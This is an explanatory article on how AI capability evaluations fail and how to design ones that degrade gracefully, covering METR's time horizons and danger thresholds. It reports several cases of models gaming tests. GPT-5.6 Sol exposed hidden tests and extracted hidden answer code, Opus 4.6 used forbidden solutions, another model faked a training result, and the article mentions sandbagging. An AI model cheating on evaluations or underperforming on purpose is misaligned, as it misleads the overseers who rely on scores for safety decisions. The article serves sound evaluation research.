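# Designing AI capability evaluations that stay informative when they fail and help predict later models

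## What capability evaluations are for and how they fail

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence system can do, such as answer questions in virology, repair a program, or break into a computer network. It is meant to measure the system's abilities, which can differ from how it tends to behave. For example, a model that can write working malware may refuse nearly every request for it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes these tests from studies of how AI systems affect people after release. The systems tested are mostly language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A benchmark is a test that many people run with the same tasks and scoring rule.

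### How an agent takes a test

Early benchmarks mostly consisted of separate questions, each with one answer to check. Many current ones test AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them use tools and work through many steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task states what the agent must do and what counts as success. The evaluator starts a clean computing environment, gives the agent its instructions and tools, and lets it work. The model issues a command, reads the result and issues another, until it finishes or runs out of budget. Each attempt is a trial, and its full record is the transcript. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then checks the outcome. In the guide's example, an agent that books flights may end by writing that the flight is booked, but the grader looks in the database for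 a reservation.

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a bug report from a real open-source project and the code as it stood before the repair. It then runs tests that the agent never sees on the agent's changes. Some of these tests failed on the old code and others passed, but all of them must pass after the changes (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

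The usual score is the share of a task suite (a fixed set of tasks) that the agent passes. The same agent can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, so evaluators also have to choose how to count repeated trials. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each trial can fairly be described as having a 98% chance of passing at least one of three trials or a 42% chance of passing all three.

### Three uses for a score

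People use evaluation results to compare models, decide on safeguards and make forecasts. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how a comparison can inform a decision about safeguards. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe to release, its developer may infer that the new model is also safe. Developers can't make this inference for stronger models, so they test them against a threshold, a level of capability at which they have said extra safeguards are needed. One such threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. An argument that a model falls short of the threshold is called a rule-out, and it requires more from a test than a ranking does.

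Forecasting matters because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI lists tracking and forecasting capabilities among the purposes of the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubted that evaluations could forecast capabilities reliably. They argued that early warning depends on a measurable "precursor" skill appearing well before the dangerous one, and that the two might appear together.

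These uses place different requirements on an evaluation. A comparison only requires ranking the models correctly. A decision on safeguards requires accuracy around one capability level, and accuracy far above or below that level hardly matters. A forecast requires a scale that holds over several generations of models, so a suite that stays informative for only a year may be good for choosing a product but nearly useless for forecasting.

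### Seven ways to fail

An evaluation is saturated when leading models pass nearly all of its tasks, so scores no longer tell them apart. It then underestimates capability, because it can't measure anything a model could do beyond its hardest task. Anthropic's guide mentions Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's one-shot coding tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work.

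Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common the condition is. They took 60 text benchmarks in wide use and compared the scores of the top five models on each. Their saturation index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $SE$ is the standard error of the gap between them. An index near 1 means that the gap is small next to the noise. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index reached 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high saturation, and on 14 it reached 0.9.

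The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how the index treats benchmark size. The standard error depends on the number of questions in a benchmark, and the study uses the square root of that number in the formula so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. For an invented benchmark of 400 questions with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 88%, the index is 0.84 (high saturation) with the square root but 0.03 (low) with the plain number. When Akhtar and colleagues used the plain number on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five bands. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so the 29 may include benchmarks where models have similar low scores, which the study calls stagnation. The exact share is therefore less reliable than the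 broader finding that the leading models are hard to separate on a large share of common benchmarks.

The same study casts doubt, to varying degrees, on some popular remedies for saturation. Keeping test questions private gave no visible protection, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, partly because more questions shrink the standard error used in the saturation formula. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

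The reverse of saturation is a suite so hard that no model passes anything. The score again understates capability, because a model close to success and one far from it both get zero. Some designers aim for this. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) passes on advice from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Such a test will last, but it provides little information until models start to pass some questions. A zero may also come from a broken task, which is most often the explanation when a model never succeeds in many trials, according to Anthropic's guide.

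Leaked answers inflate scores. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, and models train on public code, including the fixes. OpenAI probed three leading models for the contents of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had checked. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. The hidden tests for one task check for a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description never explicitly requires. GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that the parameter was probably introduced in a later version of the software, and added it to its solution.

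Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, budget and tuning that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. When elicitation is weak, the score understates the model's ability, sometimes by a lot. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of memory errors. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better tooling, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. So although a pass proves that a model has an ability, a failure shows only that the evaluators did not find it with the tools they used.

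Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, examined SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The audit judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected correct repairs, which lowered scores, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs, which raised them. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed at least about a third of those, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Anthropic's guide describes another case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where one grader marked "96.12" wrong because it required "96.124991…".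 After researchers repaired the tasks and used less restrictive agent software, the same model scored 95%.

An agent can game the scoring by earning marks without doing the work, which makes its score too high. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model that recognizes a test may also underperform on purpose, which the Frontier Model Forum calls sandbagging, and its score is then too low.

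### Failing gracefully

Engineers speak of graceful degradation when a system under strain loses part of its function and keeps the rest, as a twin-engined aircraft can still land on one engine. This reference borrows the term for evaluations, and the definition is its own, with no official standing. An evaluation degrades gracefully if its failure meets four tests:

- The loss is partial, so that the results still carry some of the information they used to carry.
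- The loss is visible to somebody who reads the results with ordinary care, without a special investigation.
- The error runs in a known direction, so that a reader knows whether the true capability is higher or lower than the score.
- What remains is still usable for a decision.

Saturation is easy to detect because the scores are visibly near the maximum. If a model scores 98%, its true level is at least that high, provided that the tasks are sound and the answers have not leaked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a saturated benchmark may still serve as a coarse filter when it can no longer rank the leading models. Weak elicitation also has a known direction, since it makes scores too low, but it is very hard to detect because the low scores look ordinary.

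SWE-bench Verified did worse than either in its last months. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems, all of which an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). If those 82 could not be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models scored 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from leaked material. Readers could not tell from the score whether the flaws lowered it more than the leaks raised it, and it took a team of engineers to find either error.

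Much of this depends on choices designers make before any model takes the test. Imagine two suites of 100 sound tasks. Each task in suite A would take a skilled person four hours. The tasks in suite B range from five minutes to four working weeks, each longer than the one before by the same small percentage. Suppose that a model's odds of passing a task are $(L/t)^2$, where $t$ is the length of the task and $L$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it passes half the time. Suppose also that $L$ quadruples with each new model.

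| Model's 50% length | Suite A, tasks passed | Suite B, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 33 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 51 |
| 16 hours | 94 | 69 |
| 64 hours | 100 | 87 |
| 256 hours | 100 | 98 |

The score on Suite A rises from 6 to 94 in two steps and then stops rising, so it doesn't distinguish the last two models, though one can handle work four times as long as the other. The score on Suite B rises by about 18 tasks at every step until the last. Its remaining failures cluster among the longest tasks, so people can tell a generation or two ahead that the suite will saturate.

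Suite B is less precise at any given length, however, because only a few of its tasks lie near it. For a model at the four-hour mark, the standard error on $L$ is roughly 20% with Suite B and 10% with Suite A, if the tasks are independent. Suite A is therefore better for someone who only needs to know whether models can do four-hour jobs, until models saturate it. Unlike the tasks in these suites, real tasks of the same length can differ a good deal in difficulty.

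Which suite is better depends on how someone intends to use the results. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, David Manheim says a useful evaluation needs information about exactly what the evaluators did, context that gives the result meaning, and actionability. On actionability, he writes that "information that doesn't change what anyone does is in a formal sense valueless." The formal sense comes from decision theory, where the value of information is how much better one can expect to choose with it than without it. If every possible score leads to the same action, even a precise score has zero value.

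Whether an evaluation result is actionable depends on the decision it informs. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model passes half of the four-hour tasks, it doesn't matter that Suite A hits 100, because the score has already settled that question. Suite B's smoother curve doesn't help a developer who has no plan for using the results. The French evaluation institute INESIA recommends settling first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is harder for forecasts, because their value lies in letting people make decisions earlier, and those decisions are harder to write down in advance.

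Manheim argues that people can learn something even from bad evaluations, especially if those who receive the results understand what the evaluators tested, so he doesn't see these problems as a reason to wait for perfect tests. He also concedes that evaluations are changing faster than the frameworks for acting on them.

Designers have tried to get around these problems in five main ways. Some order tasks by how long human experts need for them and report the length of task a model can complete. Others focus on dangerous capabilities and set a warning threshold well below the level they fear, so that safeguards can be ready in time even if the test is off by some margin. A third group combines many benchmarks to estimate one underlying ability, so that newer tests can extend the scale as older ones saturate. A fourth approach keeps the same tasks but gets more information from each run by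 giving credit for intermediate steps and reading the transcript closely. Finally, some researchers prefer to rely less on fixed tests and more on studies of real work, including experiments that compare what people achieve with and without AI.

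## Measuring AI agents by the length of task they can complete

The idea of ordering tasks by length comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, its founder, Beth Barnes (2024), described what she wanted from an evaluation her team was still building. A higher score should mean a more dangerous model, and each value should mean something in absolute terms, so that people can agree on the value at which they need safeguards. She also wanted the ticks on the vertical axis to be "evenly spaced", meaning that the score should rise smoothly from model to model, so that evaluators can state how big the latest jump was and how many more like it remain before the threshold. Her team was building a suite with tasks of widely varying difficulty so that it would give a signal at many levels.

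Even spacing would also help with weak elicitation. When asked how she could be confident that a model wasn't below a threshold only because her team had elicited it badly, Barnes answered, "Basically we can't." But on an evenly spaced scale, evaluators can measure how far extra work on prompts and tools moved earlier models, and leave that much margin below the threshold. Her own results showed why they need a margin. On a set of AI research tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to level off when it spent eight hours of computing time on one attempt, while human experts kept improving. When her team split the time into 30-minute attempts and kept the best one, the model did much better. Barnes wasn't sure this was a fair comparison with people, since most real work has no clear score for picking the best attempt and doesn't let anyone start again without consequences.

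A percentage score can't meet these aims. In the invented Suite A of the last section, a fourfold improvement raised the score by 44 points at one stage and by six at the next. Human working time works better because it has no maximum and people already know the difference between an hour's work and a week's. Evaluators can also add harder tasks without changing the unit, since a task that takes a person 20 hours does so in any suite. METR's estimates rise from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is more than 14 doublings.

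### From human times to a horizon

METR explains its method on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from a few seconds to many hours and that a program can score. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one fault reveals the next.

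METR then hires professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the same tasks. Each measured attempt is called a human baseline. METR asks these contractors to work as fast as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours, whereas the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean treats "twice as long" and "half as long" as equal distances, which suits a scale based on doublings.

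Next, METR adjusts each agent's software using a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main suite. Reviewers look for cheating and rescore runs where necessary. In theory the runs could finish in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks, partly because software and tasks break.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve, which here falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

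$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

In this formula $t$ is the human time for a task, $P(t)$ is the model's predicted chance of completing it, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. (The invented models in the last section followed this curve with $\beta = 2$.) To find the horizon at some other level of reliability $p$, set $P(t) = p$ and solve for $t$:

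$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take a model with a 50% horizon of four hours. For $p = 0.8$ the bracket equals 0.25. If $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ hour. If $\beta = 0.6$, it is $4 \times 0.25^{1/0.6}$, or about 24 minutes. This table gives the predicted success rates at other lengths:

| Task length | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.6 |
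|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% |

Two models can therefore have the same headline number but differ in dependability and risk. An employer who needs dependable work is better off with the model that has the steeper curve, while a safety team may worry more about the model with the flatter curve, because it completes one in six 64-hour tasks.

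METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. For the same model with a four-hour 50% horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 2.4 minutes if $\beta = 1$ and about seven seconds if $\beta = 0.6$. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

At its 50% horizon, a model may also pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So length explains only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty hardly changes with length for tasks that take between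 two and 30 minutes.

### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times carry over into every horizon, and some of them have a known direction. Suppose three contractors try a task, and one finishes in six hours while the other two give up. METR records six hours, although the typical contractor couldn't do the task. The recorded time is too short, and so is the horizon of any model that passes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

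Another bias makes the horizons look too long. METR's contractors start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they probably take longer than a professional who already knows it. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's time. In METR's original time-horizon paper (Kwa et al., 2025), contractors took about 5–18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make a small set of changes to METR's own code. On work of that kind, this bias is far larger than the one from failed attempts. Both biases affect every model that takes the same tasks, so they matter less for comparisons between models than for statements such as "as good as a day of expert work".

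This part of the method can fail unnoticed. High scores show that a suite is saturated, but nothing in a model's results would show that the contractors were slow or that too many had given up. ErnestScribbler also describes a bias that outsiders can't check without more data from METR. If stronger contractors took the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones, which would distort the spacing between tasks, whereas a constant error would only shift the whole scale.

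### How the suite ran out

The suite that METR introduced in March 2025, now called version 1.0, had 170 tasks, only 14 of which take people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, an agent could easily game the task, or the scoring had errors.

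The extension narrowed the uncertainty for the best models. For Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for a smaller share of the long tasks, five of 31 compared with six of 14 in the old suite, and relied on estimates for the rest.

Changing the tasks also changed the results of models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just outside its old interval. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and random noise, and thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. In practice, then, a model's horizon depends on which tasks the evaluator picks, even though horizons from different suites should in principle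 be comparable. To address this, METR retested old models on the new suite, but it could do so for only 14 of the 33, partly because some were no longer available. Forecasters who mix horizons from the two versions risk mistaking a change of tasks for a change in ability.

The next table shows how well the scale met Barnes's aims. The first five rows come from METR's January release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 essay by Ajeya Cotra of METR.

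| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Doublings since the row above | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | – | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 0.6 | 2.3 |
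| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The column of doublings is what Barnes asked for. A developer that had set a threshold at a 40-hour working week could have seen in January 2026 that Opus 4.5 was about three doublings short of it. Percentage scores don't give a comparable measure of distance to a threshold. But the estimates have wide intervals, so the true distance might have been under two doublings or nearly four.

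The last column shows the suite running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Until Opus 4.5 the upper limit stayed at about twice the estimate, and then it jumped to 5.5 times. The lower limit changed much less, staying at a little under half the estimate. A model's failures on long tasks show where its ability ends, and Opus 4.6 had few of them. By Cotra's count, it at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimates take people more than eight hours. The results ruled out a horizon of two hours, but they were hardly enough to distinguish 20 hours from 60.

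METR announced version 1.1 on January 29 and added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20. METR already described the new suite as "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from Anthropic. According to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated its horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were at the 16-hour level. Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since a model with an even chance on each would pass four or five of them about one time in five. On the same day METR posted a notice on its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

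By the four tests of graceful degradation, this is a fairly good way for an evaluation to fail. The loss was partial, because version 1.1 still works for models with horizons of a few hours, including many cheaper and older ones. The direction of the error was also mostly clear. Saturation makes results too low, so METR reported "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The interval for that estimate reaches down to 8.5 hours, though, so a cautious reader should take 8.5 hours as the floor instead of 16.

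The loss was also visible, because people at METR who knew how few long tasks they had left wrote a warning on the chart. The width of the interval didn't reveal it. The upper limit was about 12 times the lower limit for Opus 4.6 but only about six times for Mythos Preview, so someone who judged the measurement by that width would have concluded in May that it had improved. METR's intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the suite and how each run went, but not for error in the human times, as ErnestScribbler points out. They also rely on the assumption that the fitted curve keeps its shape among very long tasks, where there is little data. A news story that repeats "16 hours" leaves out both the warning and the "at least".

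Whether the remaining information was usable depends on the task length at which a decision would change. In 2024 Barnes felt "pretty fine" about models that can't do what a person can do in a day, and thought she would probably extend this to weeks. If a working day is eight hours, version 1.1 could still test the one-day threshold, because even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is just above it. The suite had too few long tasks to test a threshold of several weeks. The results were still useful for forecasting. In January Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Two months later she used results from the same nearly saturated suite to argue that her guess was far too low, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

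Cheating damaged the measurements more than saturation did. In June 2026 METR began to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. Counting them as passes makes the horizon too long, but counting them as failures may make it too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Only someone who inspects the runs can find the error. Barnes had seen a milder case in 2024, when a model skipped the training run that a task required and slightly adjusted the network's weights to imitate the result.

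By September, METR had stopped relying on the broad suite for its most demanding work. To judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 might dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, METR tested it on five tasks over ten working days. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks can inform that judgment, but they don't place a model on the same scale as its predecessors. From the notice in May until METR's next suite in November, the scale could show only that the best models were beyond its reliable range.

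### The price of longer tasks

The obvious fix is to add longer tasks, and the main objection is the amount of expert work required. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two human baselines per task, it would need $50 \times 32 \times 2 = 3{,}200$ hours of expert work, or about a year and a half for one person working full time. The real figure would be higher, because METR's method needs times from successful attempts and some people would fail. In 2024, Barnes described baselines for her AI research tasks; these baselines took about 44 expert days in total, or roughly 350 hours at eight hours a day.

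Human baselines also get more expensive as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer. A baseline for a 64-hour task costs twice as much as one for a 32-hour task, so each time the best models' time horizon doubles, baselines for the same number of useful tasks cost twice as much. Testing the models is less of a problem, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR can't save money by joining short tasks together, because it counts a task as long only if it is one coherent piece of work. It also has to find qualified people who will spend most of a week on a task whose result nobody needs, and who will finish it.

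Some of this expense may be unnecessary. ErnestScribbler's analysis implies that one person's time on a task typically differs from the average by a factor of about 2.3, so a single baseline is a poor guide to a single task. Over 50 tasks, however, the differences between quick and slow people mostly cancel. With one baseline per task, the average would be off by only about 12%. A second baseline for each task would take another 1,600 hours and reduce this to about 9%. (Both figures assume that the people are a fair sample and that their errors are independent.) Errors that all the tasks share are more worrying because they don't cancel, as when experts always guess that long jobs take twice as long as they do.

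### METR's answer, TH2

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new task suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about the release, the new suite includes tasks far longer than those in the original set, and a few open-ended tasks that call for judgment and have no automatic score. METR acknowledges that most of the human completion times are estimates. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks in this suite that would take a person about a working week.

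TH2 can measure the best models again, which version 1.1 could no longer do. It places them at about two and a half times the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting the old suite. METR also avoided paying for thousands of hours of baselines, which would have been hard to justify if the new tasks became too easy for models as quickly as the old ones did.

The weak point is now the quality of the time estimates rather than the number of long tasks. If experts guess 40 hours for tasks that take 20, every horizon in that range comes out twice as long as it should. ErnestScribbler found that if the estimates were all off in the same direction by as much as people usually differ from one another, METR's horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 40-hour horizon, that is a range of about 17 to 92 hours, or two working days to more than two working weeks. This range extends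 both below and above the horizons at which Barnes expected to stop being comfortable. A constant error of this kind would not change the growth rate, so it is less serious for someone who only wants the trend.

TH2 therefore degrades more gracefully than the old suite in one way and less gracefully in another. Version 1.1 failed by running out of hard tasks. METR could see this coming, and it made the results too low. If the estimates behind TH2 are wrong, the chart will look as smooth as before, and readers won't know whether the horizons are too long or too short.

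METR could check for this without paying for a full set of baselines. It could pick ten of 50 such tasks at random, have two people complete each one, and compare their times with the estimates. For 32-hour tasks this would take about 640 hours. If the estimates vary about as much as people's times do, ten tasks should show whether the experts are off by a factor of two on average, and METR could then correct the other 40 estimates. Choosing the tasks at random matters because the long tasks that people are most willing to finish are probably the easier ones.

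## Setting danger thresholds with safety margins

METR needs long, expensive tasks because it wants to place every model on one scale. A developer who only has to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards has an easier job. Most safeguards are either on or off, such as a filter on requests for help with dangerous biology. The evaluation therefore only has to establish whether the model is above or below a threshold, and its designers can put all their tasks near that threshold. In the first section's invented example, doing this roughly doubled the precision.

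Designers can also deliberately set the danger threshold low, so that an inaccurate test will usually lead to safeguards the model didn't yet need. Unneeded safeguards cost money and annoy users, but missing a dangerous model would be far worse. An evaluation with a low threshold can still catch dangerous models even if it can no longer rank models.

### Thresholds in current safety policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels for the risks it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open unprecedented ones. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity,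 for example, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two cover AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research and development (R&D). A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

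Developers can't safely test most of these abilities directly, for example by having a model build a weapon. A rule-out argument instead relies on a proxy, an easier task that any model above the threshold should be able to do. A model that fails the proxy is below the threshold, but one that passes may be on either side. Anthropic designed one of its suites of research tasks this way, reasoning that a model unable to do most of them wouldn't meet expectations for an entry-level researcher. A low score is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks that ability, while a high score only calls for closer scrutiny.

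### What failures and successes can prove

Suppose a model has a fixed chance $p$ of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten failures this gives $1 - 0.05^{0.1}$, or about 26%. For a run of successes the same reasoning gives a lower bound, $0.05^{1/n}$.

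| Result | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | success rate at most 63% |
| 0 of 10 | at most 26% |
| 0 of 59 | at most 5% |
| 0 of 299 | at most 1% |
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% |

When a model saturates a test by passing every task, the result still supports the claim that the model is at least that capable, but it provides no basis for an upper limit on its capability.

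Ten failures are weak evidence if an attacker can keep trying. A model with a 26% success rate is just compatible with ten failures in a row, and an attacker who also gets ten tries with it has a 95% chance of at least one success. The same holds for any number of attempts: if the attacker can try as often as the evaluators did, their clean record offers little reassurance. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 10%, evaluators need about 28 times as many failures as the attacker has tries, or 285 failures for ten tries. (This assumes that the attacker can recognize a success, which is easy for a computer exploit and much harder for a laboratory protocol.)

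The calculation assumes that the tasks are sound and represent the ability in question, but real tests often break these assumptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results on the 45 valid SWE-bench Verified problems that take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved 21.24 of them on average, just below the threshold of 22.5, although it did well on much harder tests. OpenAI had audited difficult problems from that benchmark and found flaws in most of them, so broken tasks may have lowered the score and made the model look safer than it is.

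The attempts also have to be independent. If a model fails six tasks ten times each, treating the sixty failures as independent would put the upper bound near 5%. But a model may pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, as METR saw with GPT-5. If repeated attempts at each of the six tasks always give the same result, the evaluators have only six independent observations, and the upper bound for new tasks of the same kind is 39%.

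Finally, evaluators have to bring out the model's full ability before claiming that it is at most a certain level, because better elicitation could reveal more. Cheating and leaked answers can overturn a claim that the model's ability is at least a certain level. Opus 4.6, for example, repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test about speeding up code.

### How wide the margin should be

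After a test, users will find better prompts, someone will pay for more attempts, and the developer will train a stronger model. A safety margin sets the alarm level far enough below the real danger threshold to allow for these changes. To size the margin, evaluators first need to measure how much extra effort raises a score.

Barnes's 2024 result, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with many short attempts than with one long one, was an early measurement of this kind. A newer one comes from an Anthropic test in which Opus 4.6 had to make low-level code run faster. Its best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard agent software and 427-fold with experimental software. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one. Changing the software therefore moved the same model from just under eight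 hours of expert work to more than 40.

If that gain were typical, a developer worried about models that can do 40-hour jobs should set its danger threshold at around eight hours. If it also expected models to double their time horizon before the next round of tests, the threshold should be around four hours. One task is a poor basis for a general rule, and both speedups are the best of several tries, but the example suggests that margins of 10% or 20% are too small.

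Budget matters as well. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 at several levels of effort, which determine how much text the model produces as it works:

| Effort setting | Text produced, relative to the maximum | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 55.1% |
| Medium | 77% | 61.1% |
| Maximum | 100% | 65.4% |

The first step up increases the output by 28% and adds 6.0 points. The second increases it by 30% and adds 4.3 points. The gains are shrinking, but the score is still rising at the highest output measured. If the last slope continued, doubling the output again would add about 11 points, though the true gain would probably be smaller. The agent software made a difference here too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex passed 57.5% of the tasks with the software that Anthropic used for every model and 64.7% with OpenAI's own.

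When evaluators publish such a curve, readers can judge the margin, which they can't do from a single score. If the curve is rising, the "at most" claim holds only for the budget tested. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the claim holds for larger budgets, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent plateau in 2024 showed.

Anthropic also reduces the risk of underestimating a model by testing versions without safety training, which rarely refuse, and by using the best score from any version saved during training. These precautions make the score a better measure of the current model's abilities, but the developer still has to guess what abilities the next model will add.

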